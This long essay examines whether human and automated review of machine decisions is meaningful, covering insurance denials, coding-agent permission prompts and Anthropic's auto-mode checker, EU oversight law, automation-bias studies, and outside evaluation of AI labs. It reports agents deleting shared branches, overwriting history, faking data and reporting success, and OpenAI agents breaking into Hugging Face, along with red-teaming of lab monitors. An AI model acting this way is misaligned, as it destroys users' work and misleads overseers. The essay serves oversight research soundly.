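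Other states ban AI only as the "sole basis" for a denial. Nebraska did so in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and Iowa followed in 2026. Insurers can get around this wording more easily by saying that the doctor's approval was a second basis. Drozd's reasoning suggests that a court might not accept this argument, but he was interpreting Cigna's plans and California law.

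Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and more than a dozen now have them, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Some give regulators information that could help them detect reviews done in name only. Utah will make insurers publish how many requests they approve and deny. Maryland's insurance commissioner now receives quarterly reports and can investigate a sharp rise in denials. A regulator who also knew how many doctors an insurer employed could estimate how long the doctors spent on each case without questioning them.

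State insurance rules generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal program for older people, although federal rules have required a clinician to review its denials since 2024. KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 seeking to override most state regulation of AI.

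### Approving an agent's next step

Cigna's software made the same kind of decision repeatedly. An AI agent carries out varied tasks in several steps, using tools that let it do things such as run code, send email or buy things. Its user may be asked to approve each step before it takes effect, which is known as having a human in the loop. Unlike a medical director, the user usually suffers personally if the decision is wrong.

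Programmers have used this arrangement most, so the best figures come from coding agents. With Anthropic's Claude Code, a user types a request and the agent works on it by reading and editing files and running commands. In manual mode, the program stops before each edit or command and shows the user the proposed action. The user can approve it, refuse it, or allow future commands of that type without a prompt.

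Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which an employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches," meaning unused versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The employee may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To judge the command at an approval prompt, they would have had to notice that it would affect the server and work out which branches matched the pattern. The word "delete" would not have alarmed them, because they had asked for a cleanup.

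Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company earlier reported 93 percent. High approval rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some of these rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people still exercise judgment when they are given something readable about a choice they care about.

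The number of prompts makes careful review unrealistic. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Spending Stephan's 72 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take four hours, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

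Fatigue explains the drop from 17 to 5 percent, but not why about five out of six testers approved a dangerous command early on. Perhaps they did not recognize the danger, or did not expect a prompt in a test project to matter. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so programmers with a real database at risk might do better, but probably not well enough to make the prompt a dependable safeguard.

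### How habits change with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps than new users do. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's summary of an Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share grew as users gained experience.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Anthropic's interpretation is that, with experience, people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something looks wrong.

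That may be a better use of attention, though the figures don't show whether the interruptions prevented harm. An experienced user might stop an agent because it is slow or has chosen an ugly solution. Watching also gets harder as the work gets longer. Anthropic found that among the longest sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and few people will watch a screen that long.

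Many users have instead turned off some or all requests for approval. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, since an agent that can run any Python program can write one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

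A standing rule leaves a more honest record than a hundred unread approvals, because nobody reading it later would think a person had examined each command. But the user sets the rule once, usually in the middle of a project, and it keeps applying to commands they never imagined.

### Alternatives to the prompt

Narrow rules avoid some of this danger. For example, a user can allow a program that only formats code to run without a prompt, and keep the prompts for everything else. With fewer prompts, the user might also give each one more attention. But someone has to keep the rules up to date, and a command that is harmless in one project may destroy data in another.

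An agent needs less attention from the user when it works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it has a copy of the code but cannot reach passwords, customer data or the internet. If it deletes everything there, the user can start again. The protection weakens as the work becomes more useful, because an agent that must install software or update a live website needs access outside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious to maintain, since users must configure each new capability.

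Automated checkers are the newest alternative to human approval. Gomes and McPeak, of the coding-tool company Cursor, introduced one called Auto-review after concluding that people stop reading approval prompts carefully when the prompts are frequent. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August 2026.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because the user can reverse such edits. A second AI model checks most riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting a website. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reviews more carefully any action it would block. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't affect its decision. After a block,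 the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic has published several error rates for people and for the checker:

| Who or what checked | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
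| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real cases from Anthropic's own staff | 17% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |

In the study with testers, the checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, people blocked only six that the checker had let through, and neither caught the remaining 110. Requiring a typical tester's approval as well would therefore have caught very few more.

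The 17 percent figure comes from just 52 cases of real work in which the agent was trying to help and went too far, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People make the same mistake when they approve a command because it sounds like what they asked for.

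The earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, compared with 8.5 percent when it used only the quick first decision. But the second look also raised the miss rate on the 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 percent. Anthropic chose to accept more danger in exchange for fewer interruptions, which may be sensible, since constant false alarms would lead users to switch the checker off.

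### Objections to automated approval

Anthropic benefits commercially from agents that run longer without stopping, and it reports that auto mode users at companies complete about 25 percent more sets of code changes. Its staff also designed the comparison with human testers. Anthropic published the unflattering 17 percent figure and hired outside firms for some of the tests, but nobody without a stake in the product has repeated the main experiment in these posts.

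The comparison also sets a low bar, because the people auto mode far outperformed were mostly clicking through. Anthropic conceded that the earlier version was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended isolated environments even with the checker running, because the checker can miss risks when it has too little information about the user's systems.

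Anthropic looked at sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This result agrees with the experiment but adds little to it, because users chose their own mode, those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

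Automated approval also leaves it unclear who is responsible. In the Taylor case, Judge Fuentes held the lawyers responsible for what they signed, so that the bank, its vendor and its lawyers could not all blame one another. When a program approves a command that deletes a customer's data, no one has signed anything. The user switched the checker on, the employer may have made it the default, and the developer built both the agent and the checker. Removing a meaningless approval is an improvement, but someone must still be responsible for the result.

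### A day's work from five agents

Many companies now have people review an AI agent's finished work instead of each step. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, lets research agents run overnight and give engineers their results in the morning, according to Anthropic. Adobe does something similar with its pricing pages. This approach suits software, because a programmer can read a proposed change, test it and reject it before it reaches customers, but not agents that send emails or make payments, which may be impossible to reverse.

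The evaluation organization METR estimated that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours, according to The Decoder. Agents are more reliable on shorter tasks, and a few working at once can produce more in a day than one person can check.

Suppose a programmer supervises five agents, and each finishes two tasks a day that would have taken her four hours apiece. She receives 40 hours' worth of work every day. If she spends her whole eight-hour day reviewing it, she has 48 minutes for each task.

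Whether that is enough depends on the code. If each task changes 600 lines and she can carefully read 300 lines an hour, she needs two hours per task and 20 hours for the day's output. She has time to review four of the ten tasks this way. The other six add up to 30 unreviewed tasks over a five-day week, which she must either hold back or sign off on without reading. At that rate, she can properly supervise only two of the five agents.

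Suppose that two of the ten tasks contain a serious mistake, and that she always finds a mistake in code she reads carefully. If she picks four tasks at random, she will catch an average of 0.8 mistakes a day and miss 1.2. She would do better to spend her time on code where a mistake would do the most harm, such as code that handles payments or deletes records. A minor mistake, such as a wrong color on an internal page, can wait until someone complains. She could also read the plans before the agents start. Reading ten plans at ten minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes, and rejecting a bad one would save her from reading the 600 lines of code it would have produced.

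Automated tests would help too, as long as the agent does not write them. If an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Stephan had the same problem when he compared an affidavit with the database that had supplied its figures. To find such a mistake, the programmer needs to check the program against something the agent did not produce, such as the original request, real customer data or a colleague's test.

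### What the agent leaves out

A reviewer with 48 minutes will probably start with the agent's summary of what it did, and one who relies on that summary may miss whatever the agent left out. Auto mode's checker doesn't receive such explanations.

Omissions are hard to spot. For example, an agent might be asked to write a program that calculates refunds from a file of past orders. If the file is missing, the agent might make up some sample orders and write a program that works perfectly on them. If it then reports only that the program is finished and passes its tests, the programmer has no reason to look for the file. Lorraine Doyle did not see the letters about the Taylors' flood insurance either, and the appeals court thought she should have asked. The programmer can ask every agent which files it expected but could not find.

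The five agents in the example worked separately, but an agent can hand part of its task to another agent. The second agent treats the first one's instructions as the user's, so a checker given only those instructions would treat the work as approved by the user. Anthropic therefore has auto mode check the task before the first agent hands it over, while it is still clear that the agent, not the user, chose it.

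The same thing had happened in the foreclosure business, where the signer relied on the lawyer's draft and the lawyer relied on the client's data. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help the agents, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. In her own review, the programmer could require the safety lead to list what it had checked, what it had not, and which problems the team had left unsolved.

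## How to tell whether a reviewer is reviewing

A Cigna doctor who rejected 50 claims with one click and a doctor who opened all 50 patients' records would have left much the same entries in the company's files. A law that requires human review has to distinguish between the two doctors. European lawmakers have tried to define what a reviewer must be able to do, while researchers have measured how many mistakes reviewers catch.

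### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic refusal of credit can qualify. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or another law allows it. It must then provide safeguards, which usually include a human who can step in.

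Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization could try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Europe's national data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture," and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* notes that a company is still subject to Article 22 if its employees rubber-stamp automatically generated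 profiles.

By this standard, Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC had the authority to refuse a document but ignored most of the relevant data. The lawyers who represented HSBC against the Taylors lacked authority because the bank had not empowered them to withdraw a mistaken motion.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders relied heavily on it. Article 22 therefore applies to an agency that only supplies scores if the lender's clerks almost always follow them.

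The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect in February 2026, organizations may automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement," and it lets ministers specify what qualifies. Like Judge Sigmund's approach in the Taylor case, providing human intervention on request saves reviewers' time for people who object. It does little for those who don't, and few people appealed insurance denials or contested foreclosures.

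The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively (text reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). The system must also help the overseer "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a police database, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

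An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A developer can warn users about automation bias, but it does not decide how many cases their employer gives them. Even if Stephan had known all about automation bias, he would still have had 72 seconds for each document. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for concentrating on developers and paying too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The paper also says that a duty to make people aware of something may be hard for regulators to enforce.

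### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when organizations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. The rules can also legitimize a flawed system. If an agency promises that an employee will catch the errors, it can adopt an unreliable algorithm for deciding who gets benefits that it could not otherwise defend. If the employee misses an error, the blame tends to fall on that person instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

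Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a case that fits this argument, although it involved a company. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was at fault, but Uber had one person spend hours watching a system that rarely needed help.

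Green would require an agency to show, with evidence, that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

Htin accepts much of this diagnosis but would reform the reviewer's job through negligence law. A company would be liable if it assigned a person to review automated decisions without designing the work for human abilities. It might, for example, have to make judges write down their reasoning before they see a defendant's computer-generated risk score. It would also have to train reviewers on cases where the system fails. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, would first ask whether a reviewer is needed. A chatbot that helps customers find a form doesn't need one, but a chatbot that approves refunds probably needs an experienced employee with the power to overrule it.

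Another reply is that distrust of machines can be as careless as trust in them. Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), think Article 14 assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities. But they warn that lawmakers may protect bad practices simply because humans carry them out, and overlook automation that would do better. They want the law to specify where in a process a person is needed, why, and what standard that person's work should meet.

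Green's demand for evidence survives these replies, and all of them depend on how well people actually catch a machine's mistakes.

### How well people check automated advice

Experienced reviewers catch more of a system's errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. When the supplied rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent, and very experienced ones 46 percent.

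Training in AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups and gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose. One group could consult AI advice that was correct on every case, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors with reliable advice scored 85 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73 percent.

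If both groups scored the same on the three unaltered cases, their scores on the altered ones must have differed by about 24 points. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may come from doctors losing useful help rather than abandoning a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

Mistakes are also harder to find when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. This was a simple visual task with no automated advice, but it suggests that reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves, because they have less practice at finding errors and less reason to expect them.

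Explaining the machine's reasoning to reviewers may not help them catch its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested such explanations with people who judged the tone of product reviews and answered law school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate than displaying the AI's confidence did. A reviewer may need evidence from outside the system more than a fluent argument for its answer.

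Making people think before they see the answer works somewhat better. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 participants, comparing ordinary explanations with designs that slowed people down, such as asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, though people liked them least. This supports Htin's proposal for judges, but an employer that cares about speed will be tempted to remove the extra step.

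Human review did help at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

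Unlike Stephan, the hotline staff knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records, so they could check a strange score against other information. The study shows that people outside a laboratory can notice a machine's errors without anyone pointing them out, though it does not show that the staff's final decisions were always right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. We therefore can't assume that adding a person usually improves the result. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. But in many of the experiments, the person and the AI saw the same information. A reviewer who has a borrower's receipts that the software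 lacks may add something even if the software is better at arithmetic.

### Minutes available and errors passed

An organization can begin to test its own reviewers with a simple calculation:

capacity = minutes available ÷ minutes a real check takes

If a real check takes five minutes, the low end of Stephan's own estimate, one person can review 96 cases in an eight-hour day. Stephan received about 400 requests a day. An auditor could have seen this shortfall without opening any files.

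The result depends on an accurate estimate of how long a real check takes. The best way to get one is to time a careful person who opens every record the decision depends on, including those outside the system that produced it. Asking the reviewers is less reliable, as Stephan's answer to Thomas Cox showed.

Enough time makes a real review possible but does not guarantee one. The next thing to measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong cases that the reviewer stops. For N cases, an error rate p and a catch rate c:

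errors passed = N × p × (1 − c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of 10,000 cases are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the 200 errors lets 40 through, while one who catches 2 percent lets 196 through, only four fewer than with no review.

A second reviewer can improve c only if the two fail for different reasons. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they miss a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). If both compare the case with the same faulty database, the second will miss what the first missed. The AI Act's requirement that two people check biometric matches is therefore most useful if they examine the match separately and do not see each other's answer.

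The catch rate also affects whether a review is worth its cost. Htin uses a formula from American negligence law, under which a company is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The calculation should count only the harm that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a reviewer earns $20 an hour, 2 percent of cases are wrong, and each error costs someone $1,000. A five-minute check that catches 80 percent of errors costs $1.67 and prevents an average of $16 in losses, while a 72-second glance that catches 2 percent costs 40 cents and prevents an average of 40 cents in losses.

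The cheap review may be worth no more than it costs, while the proper one is worth almost ten times its cost. But the reviewer's employer pays for the check and someone else often bears the loss, so the law has to make the employer account for that loss.

### Why a 99 percent approval rate proves nothing

Managers often have approval rates but not catch rates, and one is a poor substitute for the other. The invented reviewers below each handle 10,000 cases and approve 99 percent of them:

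| Reviewer | Wrong cases | Wrong cases rejected | Correct cases rejected | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches one error in ten | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Rejects 1 percent at random, unread | 200 | 2 | 98 | 198 |

The approval rate cannot be used to tell whether a reviewer is checking cases or only signing them, because nobody knows how many cases were wrong to begin with. It is also a bad target. If a manager thinks 99 percent is too high and orders staff to reject 5 percent of cases, they may choose the extra rejections at random.

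One way to test a reviewer is to seed errors, which means placing known mistakes among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer finds. Airports have long done this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Anthropic's study of Claude Code used the same method, and its testers caught 13.6 percent of the planted commands.

Suppose an organization plants 50 errors among the 10,000 cases and the reviewer finds 40. Her estimated catch rate is 80 percent. If she also rejects 160 cases with real errors, the real total is probably about 160 ÷ 0.8, or 200, which means she let about 40 through. But fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. Her true catch rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 percent, so she may have passed 20 to 80 real errors.

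The planted errors have to resemble the errors that matter. If GMAC had tested Stephan with planted errors, he might well have caught a mistyped balance in an affidavit, but he would probably have overlooked a missing exhibit or a test payment credited to the wrong loan. A single average would hide these differences, so an organization should measure the catch rate for each important kind of error.

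Seeding has drawbacks. Someone must remove every planted error before it takes effect, which is easy with a practice X-ray but harder with a court filing or a patient's claim. Reviewers who know about the seeds may also pay closer attention, which is useful, but the measured rate may not hold once the seeding stops. If employees expect punishment for every miss, they may protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual, so the organization should also count wrongly rejected cases.

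### What a random sample can show

Planted errors test the reviewer, while a random sample of approved cases tests what got past the reviewer. If a share p of the approved cases is wrong, and a second person checks n of them perfectly, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a share p of cases is wrong, the chance that a sample of n cases contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. With 1 percent of cases wrong, the chance of seeing no error in 299 cases is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent, so a sample of that size gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one case in 1,000 is wrong, the second person needs 2,995 cases for the same chance.

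A sample of 299 cases can show no errors even when some of the remaining cases are wrong. With an error rate of 0.2 percent, this would happen more than half the time, and 10,000 cases would contain 20 errors. The sample also has to be random. The files that federal examiners read in 2010 were not chosen at random, so they could not be used to estimate an overall error rate.

The formula optimistically assumes that the second person catches every error in the sample. If that person's catch rate is c, the chance of finding something falls to 1 − (1 − pc)^n. A second person who catches half the errors needs 598 cases instead of 299, and one who did as badly as Anthropic's testers would need about 2,200. A second person who compares affidavits with the database that supplied the figures will catch none of the errors in that database, however large the sample.

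### Skimming 400 cases or checking 96

A reviewer with 400 cases and 480 minutes can glance at each case for 72 seconds, or check 96 properly and leave the other 304 unchecked. Suppose eight of the 400 cases are wrong, and half of those are among the riskiest 96. Suppose also that a glance catches 10 percent of errors and a proper check catches 80 percent.

| Method | Errors caught, on average | Errors passed |
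|---|---|---|
| Skim all 400 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Check 96 chosen at random | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Check the 96 riskiest | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Checking a random sample catches more errors than skimming here, but not always. The sample covers 24 percent of the cases, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors in them, or 19.2 percent of all errors. A skim that catches more than 19.2 percent would do better. It could well do so when the errors are obvious, such as a missing signature or a blank field, though software could probably find those without a person.

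Choosing cases for review by risk works best when the organization knows what makes a case risky. Disputed payments, recent loan modifications and borrowers in military service would have been sensible reasons to pull a foreclosure file. But a risk ranking can miss problems that don't show up in its data. If a payment is missing from a servicer's database, nothing may mark the file as unusual.

To protect against this, the reviewer could check the 80 riskiest cases each day and 16 chosen at random from the other 320. Over 20 working days she would check 320 of the supposedly safe cases. If 1 percent of those were wrong, she would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one and learning that the ranking had missed errors.

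The record should then list the remaining 304 cases each day as unreviewed. This is uncomfortable because even the best method in the table lets 60 percent of the errors through. Checking all 400 cases would take 2,000 minutes, so the organization would need either five reviewers or fewer cases. Calling the 304 cases "reviewed" hides that choice from the people who could make it. Where the law requires a person to judge every case, as it did for foreclosure affidavits, the organization cannot lawfully check a sample instead.

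### Who measures the reviewers

An organization that tests its own reviewers has a reason to plant easy errors and accept generous results. The retest of Ocwen's loan files found an error rate three times as high as the company's own figure. That is a good reason to have someone outside the organization run the tests.

AI developers face the same problem when they assess the dangers of their own models. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and it had one of those models, Mythos 5, review the August 2026 report. The model had access to Anthropic's internal documents, code and Slack messages, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company's own product is not an independent reviewer of that company, though a model may well find contradictions that people overlook.

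On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders would examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says these evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

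EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

Anthropic likened the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Examiners are a good model for access, though their access did not keep them from missing robo-signing for years. METR lacks their authority, however, because examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot remove them.

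Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. That seems a fair criticism of calling METR an auditor. It is less persuasive as a reason to refuse the access, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them know each other. METR also has other money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

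Independence may be harder to establish for commercial evaluators. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards yet govern what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Its target date for a proposal on how governments could support them is December 15, 2026.

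### What METR could publish

Five days after the announcement, METR published an assessment made under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

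The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a real review by the test applied to robo-signers, because the reviewers found and described things in the file that could have led them to refuse. But they had only the document Anthropic had written. Like Lorraine Doyle with her printouts from NewTrak, they could see gaps in what they received but had limited means of filling them.

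In November METR reported on work with much greater access, including a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. It again agreed that the risk had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

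This access came with limits on the evidence that others could see. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a companion study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose the removals. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

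Readers of that study have to trust METR's judgment about records they cannot see, much as judges had to trust the signer of an affidavit. METR did read the records, and it said where its published evidence ended, but other experts cannot check whether the hidden material supports the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature. A financial auditor compares accounts with settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests that exist. Cotra would rather see the evidence published, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

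Publication doesn't solve the problem of access, though. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model start too late. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026, and Apollo says the behavior behind the incident arose long before the final version of the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument is still sound, because someone has to be able to see a problem before anyone can publish evidence of it.

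Evaluators can also try to defeat a safeguard, and accepting their results requires less trust than accepting an overall judgment about risk. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses. Like a seeded error, a successful attack is a case that the monitor should have caught. But skilled attackers choose unusually hard cases, so these tests reveal particular weaknesses without measuring how often the monitor catches problems in everyday use.
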